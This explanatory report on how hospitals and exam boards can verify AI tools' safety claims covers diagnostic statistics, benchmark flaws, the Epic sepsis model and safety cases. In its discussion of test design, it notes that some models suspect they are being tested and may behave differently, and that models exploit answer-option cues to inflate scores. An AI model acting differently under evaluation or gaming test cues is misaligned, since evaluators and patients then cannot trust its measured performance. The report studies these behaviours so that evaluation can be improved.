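# Safety assurance for AI in medicine and education: from claimed to measured reliability

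## What has to be shown before an AI tool is trusted

Safety assurance means producing and checking evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long practised it on aircraft and nuclear reactors. Hospitals, regulators, exam boards and schools now have to apply it to AI tools such as chatbots that advise patients on their symptoms, software that drafts clinical notes, and programs that mark essays or tutor pupils. When a developer claims that such a tool works, someone who did not build it has to decide whether patients or students should depend on it.

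A developer's accuracy claim can be badly wrong. Workado sold a tool for judging whether a person or an AI had written a piece of text, and advertised it as "98 percent" accurate. Independent testing on general-purpose text found it 53% accurate, according to a complaint the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in April 2025. The complaint alleges that this was probably because the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado was selling the tool to people who wanted to check any kind of text. The FTC later approved a final order that bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of its detectors without "competent and reliable evidence".

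Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records, put its "severe hallucination rate" (roughly, how often the AI invents something dangerous) below one in 100,000. In 2024, the Texas attorney general called the company's error figures "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by the figures, Healthcare Dive reported, but agreed to disclose how it defines and calculates any such figure it advertises. It also pointed out that the industry has no common standard for classifying these errors. By the company's account, a second AI searched randomly chosen summaries for severe errors, and a physician reviewed the ones it flagged. If so, a severe error that the second AI missed would not have been counted. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends tying every reported incident rate to a versioned specification of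 how it was measured, because the rate is not a property of the model alone.

Both companies' figures describe apparent performance, which is how well a tool seems to work based on demonstrations, benchmark scores (results on a fixed set of test questions), user satisfaction or the developer's word. Verified performance is what someone has measured on the intended task and people, using a method that others can check. The intended use covers the task, the users, the people affected and the setting. If the complaint is right, Workado's problem was that it made a claim about one use of a model that was built for another.

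### Accuracy, reliability, validity and safety

A claim that an AI tool works can refer to its accuracy, reliability, validity or safety. Accuracy is closeness to the truth, often expressed as the share of answers that are right. Reliability means getting similar results under similar conditions. Validity means measuring the right thing, and safety means that the harm from using the tool stays acceptably low.

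"Reliability" has several meanings, so anyone reading a sales brochure needs to know which one is meant. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses an international standard's definition: the ability "to perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. This is much broader than repeatability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition still, which includes robustness to changed conditions, predictable failure and limits on harm. The narrow sense, repeatability, is more useful for seeing what a piece of evidence leaves out.

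Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by running a task many times, taking the success rate *p*, and computing (2*p* − 1)². A program that always succeeds scores 1, but so does one that always fails. A program that succeeds half the time scores 0. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

An answer can be factually accurate and consistent but still dangerous. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave OpenAI's consumer health service 60 written cases, each in 16 variants, and compared its advice on urgency with physicians' judgement. One scenario was a 36-year-old man with asthma who had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. The service identified an asthma attack and, when the case included laboratory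 values, identified the raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing. Yet 28 of the 32 responses recommended less urgent care than the emergency department, where the physicians would have sent him. The service also made errors that were wasteful but seldom dangerous. For complaints that people could have watched at home, 83 of 128 responses advised more care than necessary, mostly a routine appointment, and none sent the user to an emergency department.

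In marking, a method can more easily have either validity or reliability without the other. An essay-marking program that rewards length will give the same script the same mark every time, but it will be measuring the wrong thing. A marker who attends to argument and evidence, but whose marks for the same script vary by several points between readings, has the opposite fault. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines the use of language models as judges, links systematic errors to lower validity and random errors to lower reliability. Averaging several readings of a script will therefore reduce the marker's inconsistency but not the program's bias towards long essays. Validity also depends on what a test is used for. A mathematics paper that places pupils well in next year's classes may be a poor way to judge their teacher.

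Safety needs its own score because the severity of harm matters as well as its frequency. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability that a program breaks a rule by the average severity of the breaches, and they leave the result out of their overall score. A program that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a respectable average score.

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) distinguish between these properties in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a medical study published in November. They asked three chatbots 150 respiratory questions, each one twice, in separate conversations. Physicians who did not know which chatbot had produced an answer gave it separate scores for accuracy and safety.

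| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable answers, first round | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Answers with a major safety error, first round | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Pairs of answers that agreed clinically | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

The last row is the easiest to misread because, as Xiao and colleagues stress, a pair of answers counts as consistent even when both are unsafe. Grok's answers were the easiest to read on a standard readability score.

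### Two invented examples

Real studies rarely supply every number that a decision needs, so two invented tools will serve for the arithmetic.

Example A is a symptom-advice chatbot with 100,000 users a year, of whom 2,000 (2%) need emergency care. The chatbot either tells a user to seek emergency care at once or recommends something less urgent. A serious error is an error, including an omission, that could cause substantial harm if acted on. The chatbot's most obvious serious error is to miss an emergency.

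Example B is an essay-marking system that an exam board wants to use on 50,000 exam scripts. Each script's mark counts towards a grade. If the system put 1% of scripts in the wrong grade, 500 candidates would receive a grade that was too high or too low.

Example A is plausible. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review from October 2026, found studies in which the tools recommended too little urgency in 2% to 17.2% of assessments and too much in 8% to 29%. Those rates cover mistakes at every level of urgency, so they are not rates of missed emergencies. In one study, the tool rated urgency too low in 14 of 126 assessments, none of which involved life-threatening symptoms.

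### The two-by-two table

Suppose, again by invention, that Example A's chatbot catches 90% of emergencies and correctly leaves alone 95% of everyone else. A year's use then looks like this:

| | User needs emergency care | User does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot advises emergency care | 1,800 (true positives) | 4,900 (false positives) | 6,700 |
| Chatbot advises something less urgent | 200 (false negatives) | 93,100 (true negatives) | 93,300 |
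| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a tool detects, here 1,800 out of 2,000 (the first column), or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the tool leaves unflagged, here 93,100 out of 98,000, or 95%. Prevalence is the share of people who have the condition, here 2%. Overall accuracy is 94.9%, which looks high but doesn't show that the tool missed 200 emergencies.

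Positive predictive value runs along the first row instead. It is the share of a tool's alarms that are correct: 1,800 out of 6,700, or about 27%. Nearly three in four people whom the chatbot sends to an emergency department did not need to go. Nothing has gone wrong with the arithmetic. Five per cent of a very large group is simply more people than 90% of a small one. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the general formula:

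PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If the same chatbot, with the same sensitivity and specificity, were used on a telephone line where 20% of callers had an emergency, its positive predictive value would rise to about 82%. A hospital therefore learns very little from a positive predictive value if the developer doesn't also report the prevalence.

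A chatbot's sensitivity appears to depend on which emergencies it is tested on. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that ChatGPT Health rated the urgency too low in none of 128 responses on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, but in 33 of 64 responses on asthma and diabetic emergencies. In effect, its sensitivity was 100% on the first set and 48% on the second. Monaghan and colleagues treat sensitivity and specificity as generally stable when a test moves from one population to another, though they allow that both can vary in practice. That looks optimistic for chatbots. A hospital needs to know what kinds of emergency a test contained as well as how many.

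Sensitivity and specificity also trade off against each other. In the prostate-cancer data that Monaghan and colleagues use, referring men for biopsy above a low cutoff on a blood-based measure gave a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 16%, while a higher cutoff gave 72% and 57%. Choosing a cutoff means accepting either more missed cancers or more needless biopsies, and statistics alone cannot determine which is better.

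Sorting cases into the table's columns requires knowing the truth about each one. In the prostate example, a biopsy supplies it. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* prefers the term "reference standard" to the older "gold standard" because the standard itself may be open to doubt. Xiao and colleagues discarded 10 of their 228 candidate questions because they could not establish a stable reference answer. Example B is harder because there is no comparable test for an essay. The nearest thing to truth is a mark on which experienced examiners agree, and the table applies only once the board turns marks into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a script deserves to pass.

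Each of these percentages comes from a sample, and a different sample would have given a different number. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the sample by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. ChatGPT-5.5 gave acceptable answers to 132 of 150 questions, or 88.0%, with an interval from 81.8% to 92.3%. Smaller samples give wider intervals. The same chatbot made major safety errors on 4 of the 50 high-risk questions, or 8%, and a standard calculation gives an interval of roughly 3% to 19%.

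A confidence interval accounts for chance in which cases were sampled, but not for a sample that leaves out important kinds of cases. ChatGPT Health's 52% failure rate in emergencies comes from 64 responses to just two clinical scenarios, each written in two versions, so an interval around that rate cannot show how the service handles other emergencies, such as a heart attack.

### Who acts, and with what force

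The developer makes the claim and usually holds most of the evidence for it. A regulator has legal power over the product or over what its seller says. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration oversees medical devices and the Federal Trade Commission polices advertising. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, write shared definitions and methods. Professional bodies set out what competent practice requires. In educational testing, three American associations of researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The 2014 edition has been free to read since 2021, according to the *Testing Standards* page of the National Council on Measurement in Education, one of the three.

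Only the hospital or school that deploys the tool can observe how it performs on its own patients or pupils. NIST notes that a developer and a deployer may see the same system differently. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued guidance recommending local validation and monitoring (ASHE, *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*).

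What these bodies publish differs greatly in legal force. The Workado order has the force of law now that it is final, and each violation may cost the company up to $53,088. Guidance sets out how a regulator interprets the law or what it would like to see. The FDA's guidance on AI devices is explicitly nonbinding, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) carries even less weight because it is neither guidance nor policy, but in it the FDA admits that the evaluation of many AI devices rests mainly on retrospective testing or static benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing real-world conditions.

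Accreditation is an outside body's finding that an organisation meets set criteria. Certification is similar but can be narrower. The Joint Commission's AI certification, launched in 2026, is voluntary and open to organisations without its accreditation, according to MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification*. It does not validate individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The certificate therefore gives some evidence about a hospital's management but none about the sensitivity of its chatbot. Voluntary standards such as the NIST framework become binding only when a law, contract or purchaser requires them.

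A tool may be covered by none of these. The FDA has authority only over software that meets the legal definition of a device. The Congressional Research Service found that the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, apparently none of which used generative AI. ChatGPT Health, by contrast, reached millions of users within weeks of its launch in January. If Example A's chatbot were released the same way, the first outsider able to demand evidence might be the hospital considering it for its website.

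## Why good test results can hide unsafe performance

A hospital that asks the developer of Example A's chatbot for evidence will probably receive a high test score. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash each answered about 97% of 1,273 questions correctly, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 about 95%. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) treats GPT-5's average of 95% on US medical licensing questions as "demonstrating the model's readiness for high-stakes clinical reasoning tasks".

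A high test score doesn't show that a medical AI tool is safe. The model may have seen the test questions in training, or the questions may be unlike the cases it will be used on. It may be relying on cues unrelated to the medicine. The answer key can be wrong, and the developer may have published only its best result. Even a sound result from one hospital may not hold at another.

### Test cases unlike the real ones

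The author of an exam question chooses the relevant facts, leaves out most of the irrelevant ones and makes sure there is a right answer, but a person typing to a chatbot has done none of this. Technology Networks describes a 2026 study in which 21 language models, including GPT-5, worked through written clinical cases in stages. Given all the pertinent information, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but the models did poorly at earlier steps, such as listing possible diagnoses to test. A benchmark made only of completed cases would not have revealed this weakness.

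The mix of cases in a test matters as much as their form. ChatGPT Health did much better on textbook emergencies than on asthma and diabetic ones. An evaluator could therefore accurately and honestly report its sensitivity as about 95% from a test with nine textbook cases for every asthma or diabetic one, or as 74% from a test split evenly between the two groups.

A good overall score can hide poor results in some subgroups. Evaluators can check for this by breaking the results down by type of case and comparing the mix of cases with the people who will use the tool. For a chatbot, that includes people who write badly, leave out the important symptom or use a second language.

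A model may also detect that a test is artificial. The output of some recent models includes suspicions that they are being tested, and if they behave differently as a result, test results are a weaker guide to their behaviour in use. A silent trial, which runs a tool on live cases without letting its output affect decisions, gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested.

### Questions the model has already seen

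Language models learn from text, much of it from the web, where many exam questions appear alongside their answers. A model trained on a question may be able to reproduce the answer without being able to work it out. The usual sign is a lower score on questions written after the model's training data ended. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports a subtler sign, that just mentioning a dataset's name raised models' accuracy on it, which suggests that they had learned its patterns and perhaps some of its questions.

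The obvious check is to test the model on new questions, or on ones its developer has never had access to. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that researchers can regenerate, so a new set of questions can replace one that has become public.

It is hard to tell how much leaked questions contribute to any particular score. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, probed six models for signs that they had already seen questions from the 2015, 2020 and 2026 exams. They found only limited signs, with no clear drop for the 2026 exam, which the models had the least opportunity to see. The probe did not cover the answers. But when the researchers altered the questions, the models' scores fell much further than leakage on that scale could explain.

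### Cues that should have no bearing on the answer

Multiple-choice questions can contain unintended clues to the right answer. The answer's position can be a clue, and so can the other options: if four of five options are variants of one disease, a good guesser can often tell what the question is about without reading it. Training rewards a model for right answers however it reaches them, so the model will learn to use such clues when they work. Part of its test score then measures a skill that is useless with real patients, where there is no list of answers to choose from.

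Researchers can expose unsafe performance behind a good test score by changing a detail of the test that should not affect the answers. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), shuffling the answer options changed 59.1% of a medical language model's answers. The model had picked option A 45.9% of the time, although A was correct only 32.2% of the time.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made a more demanding change to 100 questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, replacing the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. A model that had worked out the original answer for itself should choose the new option when that answer is missing. All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79% and Llama-3.3-70B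 from 81% to 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 percentage points.

Bedi and colleagues interpret these drops as a sign that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning, which is probably part of the explanation. But ruling out four plausible options may also be harder than recognising one familiar answer, and 68 questions is a small sample. The two models built to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops, so the weakness may have shrunk since the study.

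Lasik and colleagues' results suggest that the problem remained in 2026, at least in the 21 models they tested, which did not include the flagship commercial ones. Some of their altered questions had no correct option except "None of the answers is correct". Others asked for every true statement in a list and gave no credit for a partly correct set. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, scored 77% on the original questions and 47% on the altered ones. Some of that drop comes from the question format, because a guesser has a one-in-five chance with five options and a far smaller chance of naming an exact set. One small medical model, MediPhi-Instruct, scored higher on the altered versions of the Polish-language exams. It had a strong tendency to choose "None of the answers is correct", so the altered test also rewarded a bad habit.

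#### Removing the image

A simpler check for questions about medical images is to remove the image. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 this way. On questions from the medical journal *JAMA*, GPT-5 scored 87% with the images and 83% without them, so many of the questions evidently didn't need their images. The researchers then chose 175 questions from another journal, *NEJM*, that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. Each had five options, so random guessing would score about 20%.

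GPT-5 scored 66% on these questions with the images and 38% without them. To find out why the score without images was 18 points above chance, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. With all four replaced, that score fell to exactly 20%, the rate expected from guessing, so the original wrong options had been giving clues to the answer. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer. That is the worst result of the group on a leaderboard, but a hospital would want a model to refuse to interpret a missing scan.

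In another test, researchers swapped each question's image for one that matched a different option, which made a formerly wrong answer correct. GPT-5's accuracy on 40 such questions fell from 83% to 52%. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read.

Asadi and colleagues repeated the missing-image test on newer models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) and on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across six benchmarks, three of them medical, the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. This figure overstates the problem because some of the remaining accuracy comes from guessing. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 80% with images would keep more than 60% of that score by guessing at random.

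In their other experiment, they removed the X-rays from a set of chest X-ray questions and used the questions to train a small language model that could not process images. On a held-out test, the model beat every leading model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on that benchmark therefore does not prove that a model can read an X-ray.

GPT-5.1 did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out and said nothing. An evaluator who warns the model will therefore underestimate how well it can score without images. Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image, which left only about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's score on a set of microscopy questions fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That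 is below chance because the filter also removes questions that the models answered correctly by luck, which biases the remaining set against them. Asadi and colleagues therefore use the filtered scores only to compare the models that took part, and the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks.

This weakness can directly harm patients. If a patient's photograph fails to upload, a model may describe a picture it never received. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from non-existent images, it often named serious conditions, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

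### Reference answers that are wrong

Every score depends on an answer key. If the key is wrong, a tool loses marks for being right or gains them for repeating the mistake. Lasik and colleagues rewrote exam questions without their multiple-choice options, then asked six medical experts to check models' answers. In 167 of 1,200 samples, the experts rejected the question as invalid. Some of those questions were out of date, and others were poor, perhaps because they didn't make sense without their options.

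Faulty questions matter most when scores are high. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%, which leaves about 40 of 1,273 answers marked wrong. If 20 of those came from faulty questions, its true error rate would be about half the measured rate, and a gap of a point or two between leading models would mean very little.

Test scores can be wrong because of the marker as well as the answer key. Because experts are slow and expensive, researchers often have a second language model mark free-text answers. In Lasik and colleagues' study, experts accepted 220 of the 743 answers with valid expert judgements, while the AI marker accepted 270. The experts tended to penalise clinically or linguistically important errors, whereas the AI marker relied more on overlap with the wording of the reference answer. Using the AI marker alone would have raised the models' average score from 30% to 36%.

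In Example B, if the examiners whose marks serve as the key favour long essays, a program that has learned the same bias will closely match their marks. Evaluators can check for this in much the same way in medicine and education, by having several experts judge a sample independently, without seeing the tool's answer or the existing key, and looking closely at every disagreement.

### The Epic sepsis model

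The best-documented gap between a developer's figures and a tool's performance in hospitals involves both a doubtful reference answer and differences between sites. The tool calculates each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, every 15 minutes. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released the tool in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

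Epic reported an area under the curve (AUROC) of 76–83%, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. It is usually written as a decimal, with 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for random guessing.

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, which is a test on data from places or people not used to build the tool. They looked back at 38,455 stays in the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the results were:

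| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The sensitivity was therefore 33% and the positive predictive value 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Clinicians were already treating most of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged. Only 183 of them had not received timely antibiotics, and these are the patients an early warning is supposed to help.

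Much of the gap came from the reference answer, the record of which patients had sepsis and when it began. University of Michigan IHPI explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The original model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor could suspect sepsis and prescribe antibiotics, the prescription could raise the risk score, and the billing codes would later record sepsis. The model would then be credited with a correct prediction even though the doctor had already suspected sepsis. The Michigan team removed scores that came after a clinician had acted and used a definition of sepsis closer to that of US health agencies. Singh said that the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently, and that Epic's definition was not the clinically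 meaningful one.

The first model's performance varied widely between hospitals, so Michigan's poor result was not simply bad luck. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

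#### The updated model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, from the period immediately after each one switched it on. To make the sites comparable, they chose a detection rate of 60% of sepsis cases and set each site's alert threshold to match it.

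| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

This time the results were consistent with the AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic, the developer, had reported from its own three test sites. The new model outperformed the old one at every hospital and threshold. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis.

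The table still contains several warnings for a buyer. If a hospital like Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss many more cases than it expected. MetroHealth has the best AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis is less than a third as common among MetroHealth's patients. At every site, at least 74% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

The last row is easy to overlook. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that window. The reason is technically sound, but those patients still got no usable warning. Counting them as misses would lower the sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

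The new reference answer is also imperfect. It counts a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics, so the figures leave out any patient whose sepsis everyone missed. Alerts might also prompt staff to order cultures and antibiotics, which would make the alerts look correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was probably small, since the old model had already been raising alerts and the recorded rate of sepsis did not change.

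A silent trial removes that second problem. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the updated model at the Mass General Brigham hospitals for almost six months without showing its scores to clinicians. They evaluated the same scores against three established definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 depending on the definition, and the number of patients counted as having sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832.

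The mix of patients affected the results even more than the definition did. Under the definition that gave an AUROC of 0.89 overall, the AUROC was 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. The overall figure was higher partly because 68% of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home. Very few of these patients had sepsis, and they are easy for a model to distinguish from gravely ill patients. A hospital that wants to use the tool on its wards should ask for results from ward patients.

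All of this supports testing a tool locally before relying on it. An Epic spokesperson told Vaidya, a journalist who covers health technology, that local validation is consistent with the company's own guidance. Tools also need to be retested over time. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients who set off the original model's alerts rose from 9% to 21% in the three weeks after COVID-19 reached the hospitals. None of these studies shows whether the updated model saves lives.

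### Selective reporting

Selective reporting often involves no false statements. A developer could have truthfully quoted any of Dutta and colleagues' three figures. If a chatbot answers 80% of questions correctly in the long run and its developer tests it on 20 different sets of 50 questions, its best score will probably be around 90%. Publishing only that score would overstate the chatbot's accuracy by about ten points because of luck.

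Developers can also get better results through small choices of method. Lasik and colleagues ran the same exams with two sets of instructions, one of which included a sample answer that tended to sway the models. Meditron3-70B, a medical model, scored an average of 17% with the sample answer and 56% under the revised method. This change corrected a fault in the test, but a developer could show a similar improvement by trying a dozen wordings and reporting only the best. A buyer can guard against this by asking for a test plan dated before the results and a list of every test the developer ran. Studies may also leave out important measures. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* cites a review of 519 medical studies in which only 1.2% measured calibration, the agreement between a tool's stated confidence and how often it is right.

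Published research as a whole is also skewed towards what is easy to test. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Of these, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used exam-style tasks. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials, which randomly assign who gets the tool. At least a quarter of all the studies had samples smaller than 30.

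Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, searched more widely, up to June 2026, and found 84 randomised trials among 11,628 records, or 0.7%. When a trial named its model, the model was typically 21 months old at publication. Of those trials, 62% had tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, so slow research was not the main reason for the models' age. Half of them didn't specify which version they had used, so a hospital reading one of these can't tell whether its results apply to the chatbot it is being offered.

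## Stating the safety claim and choosing the measures

Before a hospital tests Example A's chatbot, it has to pin down what the developer is claiming. "The chatbot is accurate" could be true of exam questions and false of patients, and hardly any test result would contradict it. A testable version might read:

> Among adults who type their own symptoms in English, version 4.2 of the chatbot on the hospital's website advises emergency care for at least 95% of those who need it and at most 10% of those who do not. It misses a smaller share of emergencies than the nurses on the hospital's telephone line do.

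The task is to judge urgency, so a correct diagnosis alone is not enough. The users are adults describing their own symptoms, so the claim does not cover a father asking about his baby's fever. The hospital must either test such cases or direct them elsewhere. The people affected include patients already waiting in the emergency department, who will wait longer if the chatbot sends too many others there. The setting is a website, where no nurse reads the advice before the user does. The serious error is failing to recognize an emergency.

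The comparator is whatever the hospital would otherwise rely on, here its telephone nurses. This choice matters because a chatbot that compares poorly with an experienced nurse may compare well with no service. The version number should cover the model, the developer's instructions to it and any sources it searches, since a change to any of them can change the advice.

AMIA (2025), the American association for specialists in health information, similarly asked the FDA for clarity about a device's intended use and limitations, and for standard measures that go beyond accuracy. For Example B, the claim would specify the exam, the type of question, the candidates, the size of error that matters and the human markers the system would replace.

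### Why accuracy is a poor measure of safety

Suppose the chatbot only just meets the claim, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. A year's use would look like this:

| | User needs emergency care | User does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot advises emergency care | 1,900 | 9,800 | 11,700 |
| Chatbot advises something less urgent | 100 | 88,200 | 88,300 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

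The chatbot misses 100 emergencies and raises 9,800 false alarms. Its positive predictive value is about 16%, and its accuracy is 90.1%. The earlier version of Example A, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, had an accuracy of 94.9% but missed 200 emergencies. A buyer who compared the two on accuracy would choose the earlier version, which misses twice as many emergencies.

A program that told every user "not urgent" would be even more accurate, at 98%, but it would miss all 2,000 emergencies. Since 98% of users have no emergency, accuracy mostly reflects how the tool treats them, and a developer can raise it by making the chatbot more reluctant to send anyone to hospital.

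### Hazard analysis

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often errors occur but not their consequences, which hazard analysis is meant to identify in advance. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. A manufacturer that follows the standard lists the hazards, or potential sources of harm, including those from foreseeable misuse. It then traces the steps from each hazard to an injury and estimates the probability and severity. The standard does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so the manufacturer sets its own limits beforehand and compares its estimates with them. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer changes the product and checks whether the change has introduced a new hazard.

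In a missed emergency, the chatbot might recommend a routine appointment, and the user might believe it and wait while the illness gets worse. If half of the 100 users waited and a fifth of those suffered lasting injury, the chatbot's mistakes would injure 10 people a year. These fractions are invented, and a hospital would have to estimate them from its own records or from a study of how people respond to such advice. A false alarm does much less harm to any one person, but if 40% of the 9,800 users went to hospital, the emergency department would see about 11 unnecessary visits a day, and sicker patients might wait longer.

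The exercise also reveals hazards that a test of urgency would not measure. The chatbot might correctly recommend staying at home and then suggest a painkiller that is dangerous with the user's other medicines. The website might fail halfway through a conversation about chest pain.

ISO 14971 ranks safer design first among remedies, protective measures second and warnings last. A fixed rule that displays emergency advice whenever someone mentions chest pain and breathlessness is therefore better than small print saying that the chatbot can make mistakes. The rule would add false alarms, so the hospital would need to redo that part of the analysis.

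The probabilities are the weakest part. Rabanser and colleagues note that American aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Nobody could measure a rate anywhere near that low by giving a chatbot test cases, and measuring even much more common errors requires large samples.

### The safety case

A hospital that has stated its claim and listed the hazards can set out its reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. A safety case includes the evidence and the reasons it supports that claim.

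The main claim for Example A might be that version 4.2 is safe enough to advise adults on the hospital's website. The argument would be that the hazard analysis found four conditions for avoiding serious harm, and that the chatbot meets all of them:

| Condition | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot catches at least 95% of emergencies | A silent trial on the hospital's own users, checked against later medical records | Some kinds of emergency were rare or absent in the trial |
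| False alarms do not overwhelm the emergency department | A forecast of extra visits, set against spare capacity | Far more people use the chatbot than the hospital expected |
| Users understand the advice and act on it | A study with members of the public | The volunteers were younger or better educated than the real users |
| The version in use is the version that the hospital tested | A contract term and an automatic log of versions | The developer updates the model without notice |

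The argument assumes that the hazard analysis missed nothing, so it can fail even if all four conditions hold. A reviewer can see and challenge that assumption in a written argument, but a list of test results would not reveal it.

Critics object that safety cases turn into advocacy. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and discount the rest. For example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod had a safety case when it caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown for some 30 years.

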